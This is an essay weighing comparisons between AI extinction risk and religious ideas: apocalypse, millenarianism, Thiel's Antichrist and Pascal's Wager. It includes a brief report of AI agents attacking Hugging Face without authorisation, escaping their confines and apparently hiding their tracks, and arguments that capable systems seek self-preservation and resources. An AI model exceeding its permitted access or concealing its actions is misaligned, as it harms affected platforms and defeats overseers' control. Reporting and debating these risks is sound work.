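# AI Risk and Religious Eschatology: Pascal's Wager, Predestination and the End of the World

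## The argument for AI risk and the religious ideas it is compared with

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Critics often answer that this belief repeats religious ideas about the end of the world. They compare the forecast of an AI catastrophe to the biblical apocalypse, and the case for guarding against it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible gain is infinite and the stake finite. They compare the feeling that nobody can stop AI to predestination, the doctrine that God has decreed from eternity who will be saved. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, includes a kind of hell, in which a future AI punishes those who knew of it and did not help create it.

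Eschatology is religious teaching about the last things (the end of the world, judgment, heaven and hell). An apocalypse, from the Greek for "unveiling", is an end of the present world that also reveals its meaning and settles who is saved. Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth. A millenarian may expect the earth to survive and life on it to become perfect.

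The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reported a typical use of the comparison on 30 November. A British centre for religion in the media had invited Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, and Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, to debate AI and the future of humanity. Singler compared the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up at the end of the world, with the technological Singularity, in which superintelligence saves people by letting them upload their minds to computers or merge with AI. She argued that forecasts of extinction are similar because they also imagine a new order rising after the old one falls. Croft agreed that the language might mirror prophecy but did not think this was a reason to relax. He said that AI was already changing warfare, healthcare and education, and that politicians had failed for a decade to take the warnings seriously.

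### The argument in four steps

The belief that the critics have in mind concerns an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Stripped down, the argument for it goes like this:

1. People are likely to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks.
2. What such a system pursues may not match what its makers or humanity want. Researchers call this mismatch misalignment.
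3. A misaligned superintelligence could take control away from humans, or kill them.
4. So the chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on.

The first three steps are claims only about what is likely or possible. Reaching the fourth requires assigning each a probability and multiplying. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives 80 per cent to superintelligence arriving, 50 per cent to its being misaligned if it arrives, and 30 per cent to its overpowering humanity if it is misaligned. The product is 12 per cent. Halving each figure reduces the product to 1.5 per cent, an eighth of what it was, so fairly mild disagreements about the steps can produce a large one about the conclusion. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called p(doom), and estimates differ enormously.

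Every step of the argument for AI risk has its opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) mapped the dispute by using language models to analyze interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models extracted each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and implied.

The most common objection among the optimists is to the first step. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while nine on the other side argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. The interviews go back to 2018, so some of the doubters were describing systems that engineers have long since replaced. David Watts, a biophysicist interviewed in *AI takeover* in the Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now, rejects the step for a different reason, calling the belief that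 superintelligence is inevitable a "myth, based upon a materialist worldview". But the argument only requires superintelligence to be likely, and a person can believe that without having a view about materialism.

The pessimists' most frequent argument on the second step, made by twelve speakers, was that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, and that most possible goals leave no place for humans. Five speakers replied that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which no machine has been through. Four thought that a mind clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics. There is now some evidence of small-scale misalignment in existing systems. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI development platform Hugging Face without authorisation.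 Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, write that the agents escaped their confines and appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. The two sides disagree about whether such misalignment would persist in a far more capable system, and whether it would prove fatal there.

Two of the podcast's guests, both computer scientists, disagree sharply about the third step. Yann LeCun holds that engineers can control AI's behaviour through design, improving safeguards bit by bit, as they did with jet engines over decades. Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling a superintelligence is impossible and that a single failure could be fatal. Others take positions in between. One speaker pointed out that machines depend on human infrastructure, so a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI and leave some people alive. John Wyatt, a research scientist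 whom Evangelicals Now also interviewed, finds extinction "overblown" but has little doubt that AI agents can do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

Five speakers wanted to address nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other better-established threats before acting on AI risk, and two denied that anyone can assign a valid probability to an unprecedented event. Eight said the danger was human misuse of AI, which is a reason to act on a different problem. Three speakers argued against waiting because the first serious failure may also be the last, leaving nobody able to learn from it.

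### Autumn 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In September 2026, people inside the AI laboratories began to warn of it publicly. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor Coxon's previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. According to Coxon, the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

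Others followed, and the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* lists two who left Google DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai feared that humanity might be running out of time, and Josh Engels doubted that current systems were aligned well enough to begin improving themselves safely. More than 1,300 computer scientists had already signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Amodei worried that within a year, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over the entire internet.

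Public unease also grew, including in churches. Mint's *AI has a god problem* reports that Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150, said no other subject in roughly fifty years of preaching, including war and the economy, had caused as much anxiety. Hutchinson preached on AI from the Book of Revelation, and said that when secular experts predict doom, people conclude that the preacher must have been right. He makes the same comparison as the critics, but treats the likeness as support for the prophecy. Aleteia, a Catholic site, was calmer. It said Coxon's post called to mind "every apocalypse warning that has ever been made", and that Christians should work to prevent such disasters while trusting that God is in control of history.

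The reaction in Washington was hostile. Donald Trump called the fears a hoax and, when a reporter asked about human extinction, said his only concern was losing the AI race to China. His administration singled out effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and whose donors helped fund Anthropic at its start. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a memo that circulated in the White House attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and *sectaria*, a Spanish word for sectarian or cult-like. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared it to Marxism. In these attacks, "cult" is one insult among several and is not supported by any analysis of doctrine.

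More careful sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story of a world-ending machine because it flatters the supposed geniuses who build it, and that critics should challenge this framing rather than argue over the percentages. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the association Christians in Science, noticed that AI companies began urging caution just as their investments started to look shaky. Such motives may be real, but the suspicion applies less to someone like Coxon, who gave up a job to issue the warning.

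### Form, descent and function

When critics say that AI risk is "like a religion", they may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

People who compare AI risk to religion may mean that the argument has the same form as a religious one. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn interprets Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as an eschatological vision, similar to the prophecy that swords will become ploughshares. A claim of this kind needs an exact account of both the doctrine and the forecast, including the features that don't match. Otherwise the claim is too easy to make, since any prediction of a great change has a before, an after and somebody who saw it coming. Kahn's example is also a promise of plenty, so showing that the forecast of extinction has the same form would require a separate comparison.

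People who compare the argument for AI risk with religious ideas may mean that it descends from them. In The Korea Daily's summary, one camp of scholars regards the warnings as a technological adaptation of older doomsday prophecies. That is a historical claim, and likeness alone can't establish it. A historian would want to know who read what, who taught whom, and which phrases passed from one text to another. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) summarises an example of such work, the genealogy that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru proposed in 2023. They trace today's AI debate through seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a pressing moral priority). The ancestors in Mathur's summary are modern ideologies, so anyone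 who claims a religious origin has to trace the line further back.

Or they may mean that the belief does for its holders what religion does for the faithful. Malone News' *The Tech Boys’ New Religions*, a partisan newsletter, maintains that ideas about superintelligence and simulated worlds now give some young technologists meaning, belonging and moral purpose. Its chief exhibit is the Zizians, a radical group from the edges of the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene whom it links to six deaths. An extreme case like that reveals little about the ordinary safety researcher. The evidence to look for would be interviews, surveys and time spent among the people concerned, along with a comparison group who accept the same forecast and get no community out of it. Comfort, at any rate, seems to be in short supply. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, spent a week at the United Nations telling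 people about being "completely terrified". (Sermons on hell were not comforting either, so this doesn't settle much.)

Each of these claims can be true without the others. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the earth is predicting a sudden end for everyone, but the calculation isn't derived from Revelation and probably gives the astronomer no sense of belonging. The seven-day week descends from religion but predicts nothing. A football club can provide fellowship, ritual and a sense of purpose without any doctrine about the end of the world. A critic who has shown one of the three claims therefore still has to argue for the other two, and whether any of them would count against the four steps is a separate question.

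### How often people make the comparison

The comparison is easy to find in newspapers and sermons, but it looks rare among people who argue about AI at length, at least in the only sample anyone has counted. Truong and colleagues first released their study in December 2025, and the September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493 of the podcast. It contains 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concern extinction: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers sorted the optimists' reasoning on extinction into 38 distinct arguments, one of which is that talk of doom is a religion-like error. One speaker made this argument once, among 101 chains of reasoning on the optimistic side.

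That speaker's argument was more about standards of proof than about the apocalypse. The speaker claimed that people who predict doom make up a mechanism without evidence when they have to name one. Since religions also work by believing things without evidence, the speaker concluded that a new religion is forming, and that it does harm once it starts to influence regulation. A defender could answer this by providing a mechanism supported by evidence. Two other speakers traced the fear to a century of fiction about robot takeovers, and another attributed it to the status anxiety of clever men. These are the only four of the 101 chains that explain where the fear comes from or what it resembles.

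Most of the disagreement was about AI. The researchers formed 7,477 pairs of one optimist and one pessimist, and looked for the earliest point at which each pair's reasoning split. In 40 per cent of cases, the pair first split over a belief about causes, such as whether intelligence leads to a drive for power. In 26 per cent they first split over a forecast, and in 11 per cent over values.

The count has limits. Podcast guests are a small and unusual group, about 88 per cent of them men in the study's first version, and a guest in a friendly three-hour interview has less reason to use a put-down than a columnist does. The method also looks for premises that lead to a conclusion, so it would probably miss a passing remark that people worried about AI sound like a cult. The figure measures how often a guest gives the religious comparison as a reason for thinking that AI will not kill us, which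 happened once in several hundred long interviews.

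## Apocalypse and millennium: the comparison with end-times stories

Religious beliefs about the end of the world vary a great deal, so anyone who compares AI forecasts with them needs a standard. The usual one comes from the historian Norman Cohn, whose book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) studied medieval sects that expected God to remake society very soon. Cohn called a movement millenarian if it hoped for a salvation with five marks:

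1. Collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group.
2. Earthly: it happens in this world and not in a heaven elsewhere.
3. Imminent: it comes soon and suddenly.
4. Total: it makes life perfect, where a reform would only make it better.
5. Miraculous: supernatural powers accomplish it or help to.

Millenarianism takes its name from the thousand years in the Book of Revelation during which Christ reigns with the resurrected martyrs before the last judgment. Later scholars loosened Cohn's definition. According to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Catherine Wessinger's influential version allows salvation to be heavenly, earthly or both, and includes secular believers, such as UFO groups who expect extraterrestrials to intervene. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, an article in a theological encyclopaedia, concedes that any exact definition is partly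 stipulative. AI forecasts fit a looser definition more easily, so we learn less from the fit. Cohn's version has the advantage that a belief can clearly fail to meet it.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison between AI and the ancient apocalypses. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books about robots. A later book with the same main title (Geraci, 2010) argued that hopes of this kind now affect a broad range of Western culture.

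Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, names the texts on each side of the comparison. The ancient ones are 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul, Revelation, and 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, two Jewish books from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. These writings describe events that God planned in advance. Evil powers make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat them and found a kingdom free of evil. Because sin has tainted human beings, they need glorified, angelic bodies to live there forever.

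The modern texts are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In these books the enemy is the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, which Moravec calls a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The new kingdom is cyberspace, where human minds will live for ever as software. Powerful enough computers will even resurrect the dead by simulating them. Both writers take identity to be a pattern in the brain, so they count a good simulation as the same person. Evolution replaces God's plan. According to Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially, so the Singularity is bound to come.

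The match is close, and Kurzweil openly calls the work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. But Moravec and Kurzweil want to get rid of the body, which Christian teaching says God will raise. According to Geraci and Robinson, Noreen Herzfeld, who works on both theology and computing, objected in 2002 that such a future conflicts with most Christian promises of transcendence.

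Geraci sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. The four main books present superintelligence as something to look forward to. Among the supporting authors, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis comes closest to giving a warning. He expected a catastrophic war over whether to build godlike machines, but still thought it morally good to build them.

### Where the hopes came from

Geraci also claims that these hopes descend from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. The historian David Noble had already traced a longer history in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), which Sigal Samuel retold in a 2023 essay for Vox. It begins with Genesis, where Adam and Eve lose their perfection and become mortal. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena reasoned that if God made Adam in the image of a creator, making things was part of what humanity had lost. He called the mechanical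 arts "man's links with the Divine" and a means to salvation. Monasteries took up the idea and became centres of engineering. In the thirteenth century Roger Bacon looked for an elixir that would give people the immortal bodies Paul had promised. Three centuries later, Francis Bacon rejected alchemy as unscientific but still expected technology to overcome death, for the glory of God. The history continues to Kurzweil and the AI executives he influenced.

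The medieval part of this history rests on what people wrote about their own motives. The evidence for the last part is weaker, because people who fear death can want to live for ever without any influence from Eriugena. Samuel at first assumed that religious thinkers and AI thinkers had independently reached the same answers to the same anxieties, but she changed her mind after learning the history. Japan offers a rough test. Geraci describes Shinto priests performing rituals when robots arrived in factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori writing that robots have the Buddha-nature. Hopes of leaving the body behind took hold in the West. If they came only from a universal fear of death, we would expect them to be just as prominent in Japan. But the two cultures differ in many other ways, which might also explain the contrast.

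Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru's genealogy, published in full in 2024, starts much later. They call the seven movements TESCREAL, after their initials: transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic 1990s branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should steer it), cosmism (the hope of merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. They mainly argue that these movements inherited their ideals from twentieth-century eugenics. They treat religion partly as something the movements replace. Julian Huxley, the eugenicist and biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", also wrote a book called *Religion Without Revelation*, and Torres has called longtermism a quasi-religious worldview.

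Of the movements in the bundle, cosmism probably has the best claim to a religious ancestor. Its name goes back to a Russian movement whose founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, was an Orthodox Christian who taught that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead through science. But people who share a movement's conclusion may not have got it from the movement or its ancestors. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, came to fear AI after a career spent building neural networks, and nobody has shown that Fyodorov influenced him.

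### Two forecasts and Cohn's five marks

Most of this history concerns the hope that superintelligence will bring abundance and immortality. The belief that it will kill everyone fits Cohn's list much less closely.

The salvation in Kurzweil's books is collective, and nobody has to believe in it to benefit. Even a lifelong critic of the Singularity could upload. Extinction is collective only in the sense that everybody dies. A researcher who had warned of it for twenty years would die along with the executives who ignored the warnings, and nobody would be left to acknowledge that the researcher was right. In Revelation, by contrast, the martyrs who refused to worship the beast come back to life and sit on thrones. The early scholars of millenarianism whom CenSAMM cites considered the survival and vindication of a chosen group typical of it. Other religions have similar expectations. Muslim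 traditions expect the Mahdi to found a kingdom on earth, and in Hindu tradition Kalki will come to separate the righteous from the wicked.

The abundance is also earthly, at least at first. Even cyberspace runs on physical computers, and Moravec and Kurzweil expect it to expand from earth into the universe. Extinction would also happen on earth, but nothing good would follow it, at least for humans.

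AI forecasts and end-times prophecies can both predict that the end is near. Jacob Coxon's warning about AI points to the end of this decade, and the followers of one medieval abbot settled on 1260. But the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on a near date. Somebody who expects superintelligence in eighty years, after a slow and visible build-up, can accept every step of it.

Whether the optimists' predictions meet Cohn's standard of totality depends on the optimist. The standard is perfection, so a world in which AI cures most diseases and money stops mattering would fall short, even though it would be a vast improvement on this one. A world without death, in which the dead return, comes close to perfection. Extinction is total in extent, but it doesn't make the world perfect.

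Neither forecast involves a miracle, since both sides think of superintelligence as a machine that engineers build. Critics reply that the machine in these stories has godlike powers. It may, and it is reasonable to doubt that any real system could have them, but believing in an extremely capable computer does not require believing in the supernatural. The optimists' hope that this computer will raise the dead comes closest to a supernatural belief.

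The hope of abundance and immortality therefore has three of Cohn's marks, and its strongest form has a fourth. Strictly speaking, the forecast of extinction has none, because each mark describes a salvation and the forecast doesn't include one. A mixed case is the view, held by some people, that intelligent machines are humanity's rightful heirs, so the end of the human species could complete history rather than cut it off. That belief is much more like an apocalypse than the ordinary fear of extinction is, but the people who hold it aren't the ones warning about extinction.

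### Apocalypse and extinction

In *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan distinguishes religious apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the meaning of events by revealing what history was for and giving everyone what they deserve. Extinction reveals nothing, because it leaves no one to whom anything could mean something. Moynihan concludes that existential risk is a thoroughly modern idea and "far from being a secular reprise" of religious prophecy.

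The book explains why the idea arrived so late. Many earlier thinkers accepted the principle of plenitude, which holds that whatever can exist will exist at some time. On this view, a species that dies out will eventually return. Most also believed that value was built into the universe. According to the arts magazine Tank's summary of Moynihan's account, people assumed that the total amount of value stayed constant whatever humans did, either because God guaranteed it or because everything recurs for ever.

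Several discoveries undermined this picture. Fossils showed that whole species had vanished, and evolutionary biologists later argued that an extinct species does not evolve again. Statisticians began to treat humanity as a single population whose size and future they could try to calculate. During the Enlightenment, philosophers came to see reason and morality as belonging to thinking beings rather than to nature. If value exists only where such beings do, it would end with their extinction, and preventing that becomes someone's responsibility.

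A person who predicts the Last Judgment thinks justice is certain to be done, while a person who predicts extinction thinks it may stop. A specialist could surely find exceptions to a generalisation about "most of Western history", but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

The same disagreement appears over providence, the doctrine that God governs the world and directs it to a good end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* finds the opposite attitude in much of the thinking about AI risk, especially in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to start the field. Deep atheists, in Carlsmith's sense, not only deny that a good God exists but also distrust the other things that might have guided the world to a good end, including nature and intelligence.

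Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in two stages. First, if a perfect God made the world, whatever is real must ultimately be good, even if nobody can see how. Without God, there is no longer any reason to expect what is real to be good. People value only a few of the ways matter could be arranged, so an arrangement that nobody chose will probably be worthless to them. Second, intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but on this view it can't determine what the mind wants. A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would become superb at making them, but reasoning would never lead it to become kind.

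The second stage supports the step from superintelligence to misalignment. To a deep atheist, the podcast guests who trusted a superintelligence to reason about ethics were believing in providence over again, with reason in God's place. (A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths needn't be embarrassed by that, though Carlsmith points out that a machine might know such truths and still not care about them.)

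Carlsmith has reservations. Someone who thinks that a good world is one without suffering should expect an arbitrary universe to be fine, since most arrangements of matter don't suffer. Evidence also soon outweighs starting assumptions, and constant vigilance takes a lot of effort. He also notices something reverent in the way these atheists insist on facing the truth, however bad it is. Nielsen (2025) observes in *Notes on deep atheism* that personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can bring people to this attitude, often by changing their emotional disposition more than their beliefs. Yudkowsky, who comes from an Orthodox Jewish family, had a brother who died at nineteen, and he wrote with fury about relatives who had to believe that a loving God had arranged it. This is arguably religion's question with the opposite answer, but the difference matters here because people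 who think that nobody is in charge have to prevent the catastrophe themselves.

### Heaven and hell as a pair

Critics reply that hardly anyone fears extinction from AI without also hoping for paradise. Samuel writes in Vox that AI builders offer salvation if superintelligence goes well and doom if it goes badly, just as Christian teaching about the last things offers heaven or hell. The doom may not resemble an apocalypse by itself, but it does when paired with the promise of paradise.

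There is good evidence for the pairing of apocalypse and millennium. Yudkowsky founded a research institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and only later turned to its dangers. Moynihan writes in his book that research on existential risk is driven mainly by optimism about humanity's future, which on some projections could contain as many as a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) human-like beings. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write that nearly all "AI Doomers" think AI development is a net good. People can think this and still ask the industry to slow down.

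The journalist Adam Becker attributes predictions of both destruction and paradise to one ideology. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes a belief in technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, makes money for its believers, and promises escape from all ordinary limits. In an Atlantic article discussed by Religion News Service, Becker adds that predictions of destruction serve the same interests as predictions of paradise, because both make the technology look immensely powerful. Amazon seems to use this effect in a Super Bowl commercial for its Alexa+ assistant, which shows the assistant killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways.

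One of Wessinger's types of millenarianism, which CenSAMM calls avertive apocalypticism, suits the pairing better than anything in Cohn. It holds that a great catastrophe is coming, that people can avoid it by responding correctly, and that doing so can bring collective salvation. Someone who works on AI safety in order to reach a world without death fits this description well, but a person who only wants to keep people from dying fits just the part about avoiding a catastrophe. That part also applies to ordinary disaster prevention, such as building flood barriers.

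The hope and the fear also rest on separate arguments. How someone feels about the promised paradise is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A person could, for example, find the idea of uploading ridiculous and still think that a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal. Critics can fairly say that the paradise affects the stakes, because the more glorious someone expects humanity's future to be, the worse its loss will seem.

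Johnson also points out that both stories make survival conditional. Believers will be spared if they are faithful, and humanity will be spared if engineers align AI with human values. But faith saves the faithful, while alignment would save everyone and its failure would kill everyone, whether or not they had believed the warnings. Nor would those deaths be a punishment, as hell is. The prophet Jonah, whom Johnson mentions in passing, is a better biblical parallel. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they repent, and God spares all of them. His warning can change what happens, whereas in the apocalypses that Geraci studied, God has already settled the outcome.

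Samuel's essay also mentions the golem, the clay figure that rabbis bring to life in Jewish folktales. In some versions it saves the community from persecution, and in others it runs out of control and kills people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used it in 1964 in *God & Golem, Inc.*, a book about the dangers of intelligent machines. Few religious precedents for misalignment are closer than the golem, and its story isn't about the end of the world.

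### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

So far the comparison has been used against people who build superintelligence or warn about it. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, uses it against people who want to restrain technology. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world before Christ returns. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which reported on recordings that The Washington Post had reviewed, Thiel called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He argued that people who propose limits on technology threaten to destroy the United States and bring about a global totalitarian regime. In another passage, which Fortune (2026) quotes, he described the modern Antichrist as a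 "Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel named Yudkowsky alongside Thunberg.

The biblical basis is a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". On Thiel's reading, the Antichrist gains power by promising to protect a frightened world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that the "legionnaires" are naive people who needn't intend harm, but whose treaties and moratoriums would create the machinery a tyrant could later use.

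Thiel developed the theology in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay in First Things written with Sam Wolfe. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades. Its literary model is a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who writes a bestseller on universal peace. Its modern suspect for the role is Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Thiel's attack on AI safety comes from the lectures. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulating it, so Lichtenberg's reading of the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator goes beyond the text.

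Thiel's lectures contain a serious worry that doesn't require an Antichrist. An authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could do many other things too, and a permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. People can argue about whether that risk is larger than the risk from AI. Calling the other side servants of the Antichrist makes this harder, as Lichtenberg says, because people can't discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with opponents they regard as evil. Lichtenberg also thinks it convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. That is a fair reason to read Thiel warily, though sceptics have the same kind of suspicion about AI companies that issue warnings.

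Almost every group in the AI debate has now been accused of dangerous religious belief. Samuel and Geraci see religious thinking in the people who want to build superintelligence, Becker sees it in both the optimists and the pessimists, and Thiel says some of the people who want to slow down are helping the Antichrist. These groups disagree about what AI will do, so the comparison alone isn't enough to tell whose forecast is wrong.

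### What churches say

Most large churches are not millenarian in Cohn's sense. According to CenSAMM, some early Christian writers expected Jesus to return physically and rule on earth, but in the fifth century Augustine encouraged a spiritual reading that much medieval theology followed. Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can work out how long the world has left. Critics who liken a dated forecast of doom to "Christian eschatology" are therefore thinking of one strand of Christianity that many theologians have opposed. A Christian who believes the dead will rise can also accept that AI might kill every living person without accepting that this would be the end of them, whereas for secular researchers the loss would be final.

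The Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, from January 2025, mentions the concern of some researchers that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of humanity, and says that this "demands serious attention". The note also rejects the worship of AI, warning that it is idolatry to put something humans have made in God's place.

Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, to the subject. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that he sees AI more as a matter for the Church's social teaching than as a sign of the last days. Wagman (2026) summarises the encyclical as calling for AI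 to be "disarmed and regulated in the service of humanity". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the Pope at its release on 25 May and acknowledged that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing.

At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel accused Pope Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", the National Catholic Reporter writes. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he reasoned that the Pope's calls for regulation would slow American companies down and give China an advantage in AI.

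## Pascal's Wager and its versions about AI

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who helped found probability theory, died in 1662, leaving notes for an unfinished defence of Christianity. The notes, later published as *Pensées*, include his wager. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal wrote that "reason can decide nothing here" and asked which way it is wiser to bet. Declining to bet has the same result as betting against God, so everyone has to choose.

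### The original wager

Philosophers now set out the bet as a table, in which each cell gives the value of an outcome to the person betting.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Eternal happiness (infinite) | Some worldly pleasures lost (finite) |
| Wager against God | Salvation lost (finite) | Ordinary life (finite) |

Some readers put an infinite loss in the bottom left cell, for hell. But Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect, so the usual version keeps the loss finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the argument three premises:

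1. The payoffs are the ones in the table.
2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence some positive probability, however small.
3. Rationality requires you to choose the act with the highest expected value.

Pascal's Wager offers a reason to bet on God without offering evidence that he exists. It relies on expected value, which you calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails has an expected value of $4.50. Now let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is (*p* × ∞) plus a finite amount, so it is infinite. The expected value of wagering against God is finite. This is true whether *p* is a half or one in a billion, so a person who thinks God very unlikely should still wager for him.

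An atheist can escape by setting *p* at exactly zero, but that means being certain. Most of the debate concerns four other objections.

The best known objection comes from Denis Diderot, who said in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as well this way. If reason can decide nothing, then many gods might exist, and each would need its own column in the table. Some might punish the people who bet on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who does this, and Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, imagines a God of Atheism who hides to test our scepticism and tortures believers. The philosopher James Cargile showed how easily we can multiply gods by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else.

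Pascal's defenders reply that when several bets all have infinite expected value, you should take the one you are most likely to win. They argue that some gods are more probable than others, because a long tradition supports them or because a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with unusual preferences. The appeal to tradition counts against Cargile's gods but not against the imam's religion, which also has a long tradition. One defender says that for Parisians in 1660 the only live options were Catholicism and atheism. But they knew about Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* rejects the excuse that Pascal was unaware of other cultures. Ranking the gods is sensible, but it requires reason to judge how probable each one is, and Pascal began by saying that reason couldn't settle such questions.

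Critics also object to infinite value. Suppose you prefer heaven to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Standard decision theory assumes that some gamble between heaven and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to you. If heaven is infinitely valuable, no such gamble exists, because any positive chance of heaven is worth more than the dollar and a zero chance is worth less. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a defender can replace the infinite reward with a finite one large enough to persuade whoever in the audience gives God the lowest positive probability. This fixes the mathematical problem but leads to Pascal's mugging, in which any stranger can get you to hand over your wallet by promising a large enough reward.

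Alan Hájek also objects that the conclusion doesn't follow even if salvation has infinite value. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value if there is some chance you will end up a believer afterwards. If every act has infinite expected value, the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value gives no reason to prefer one over another.

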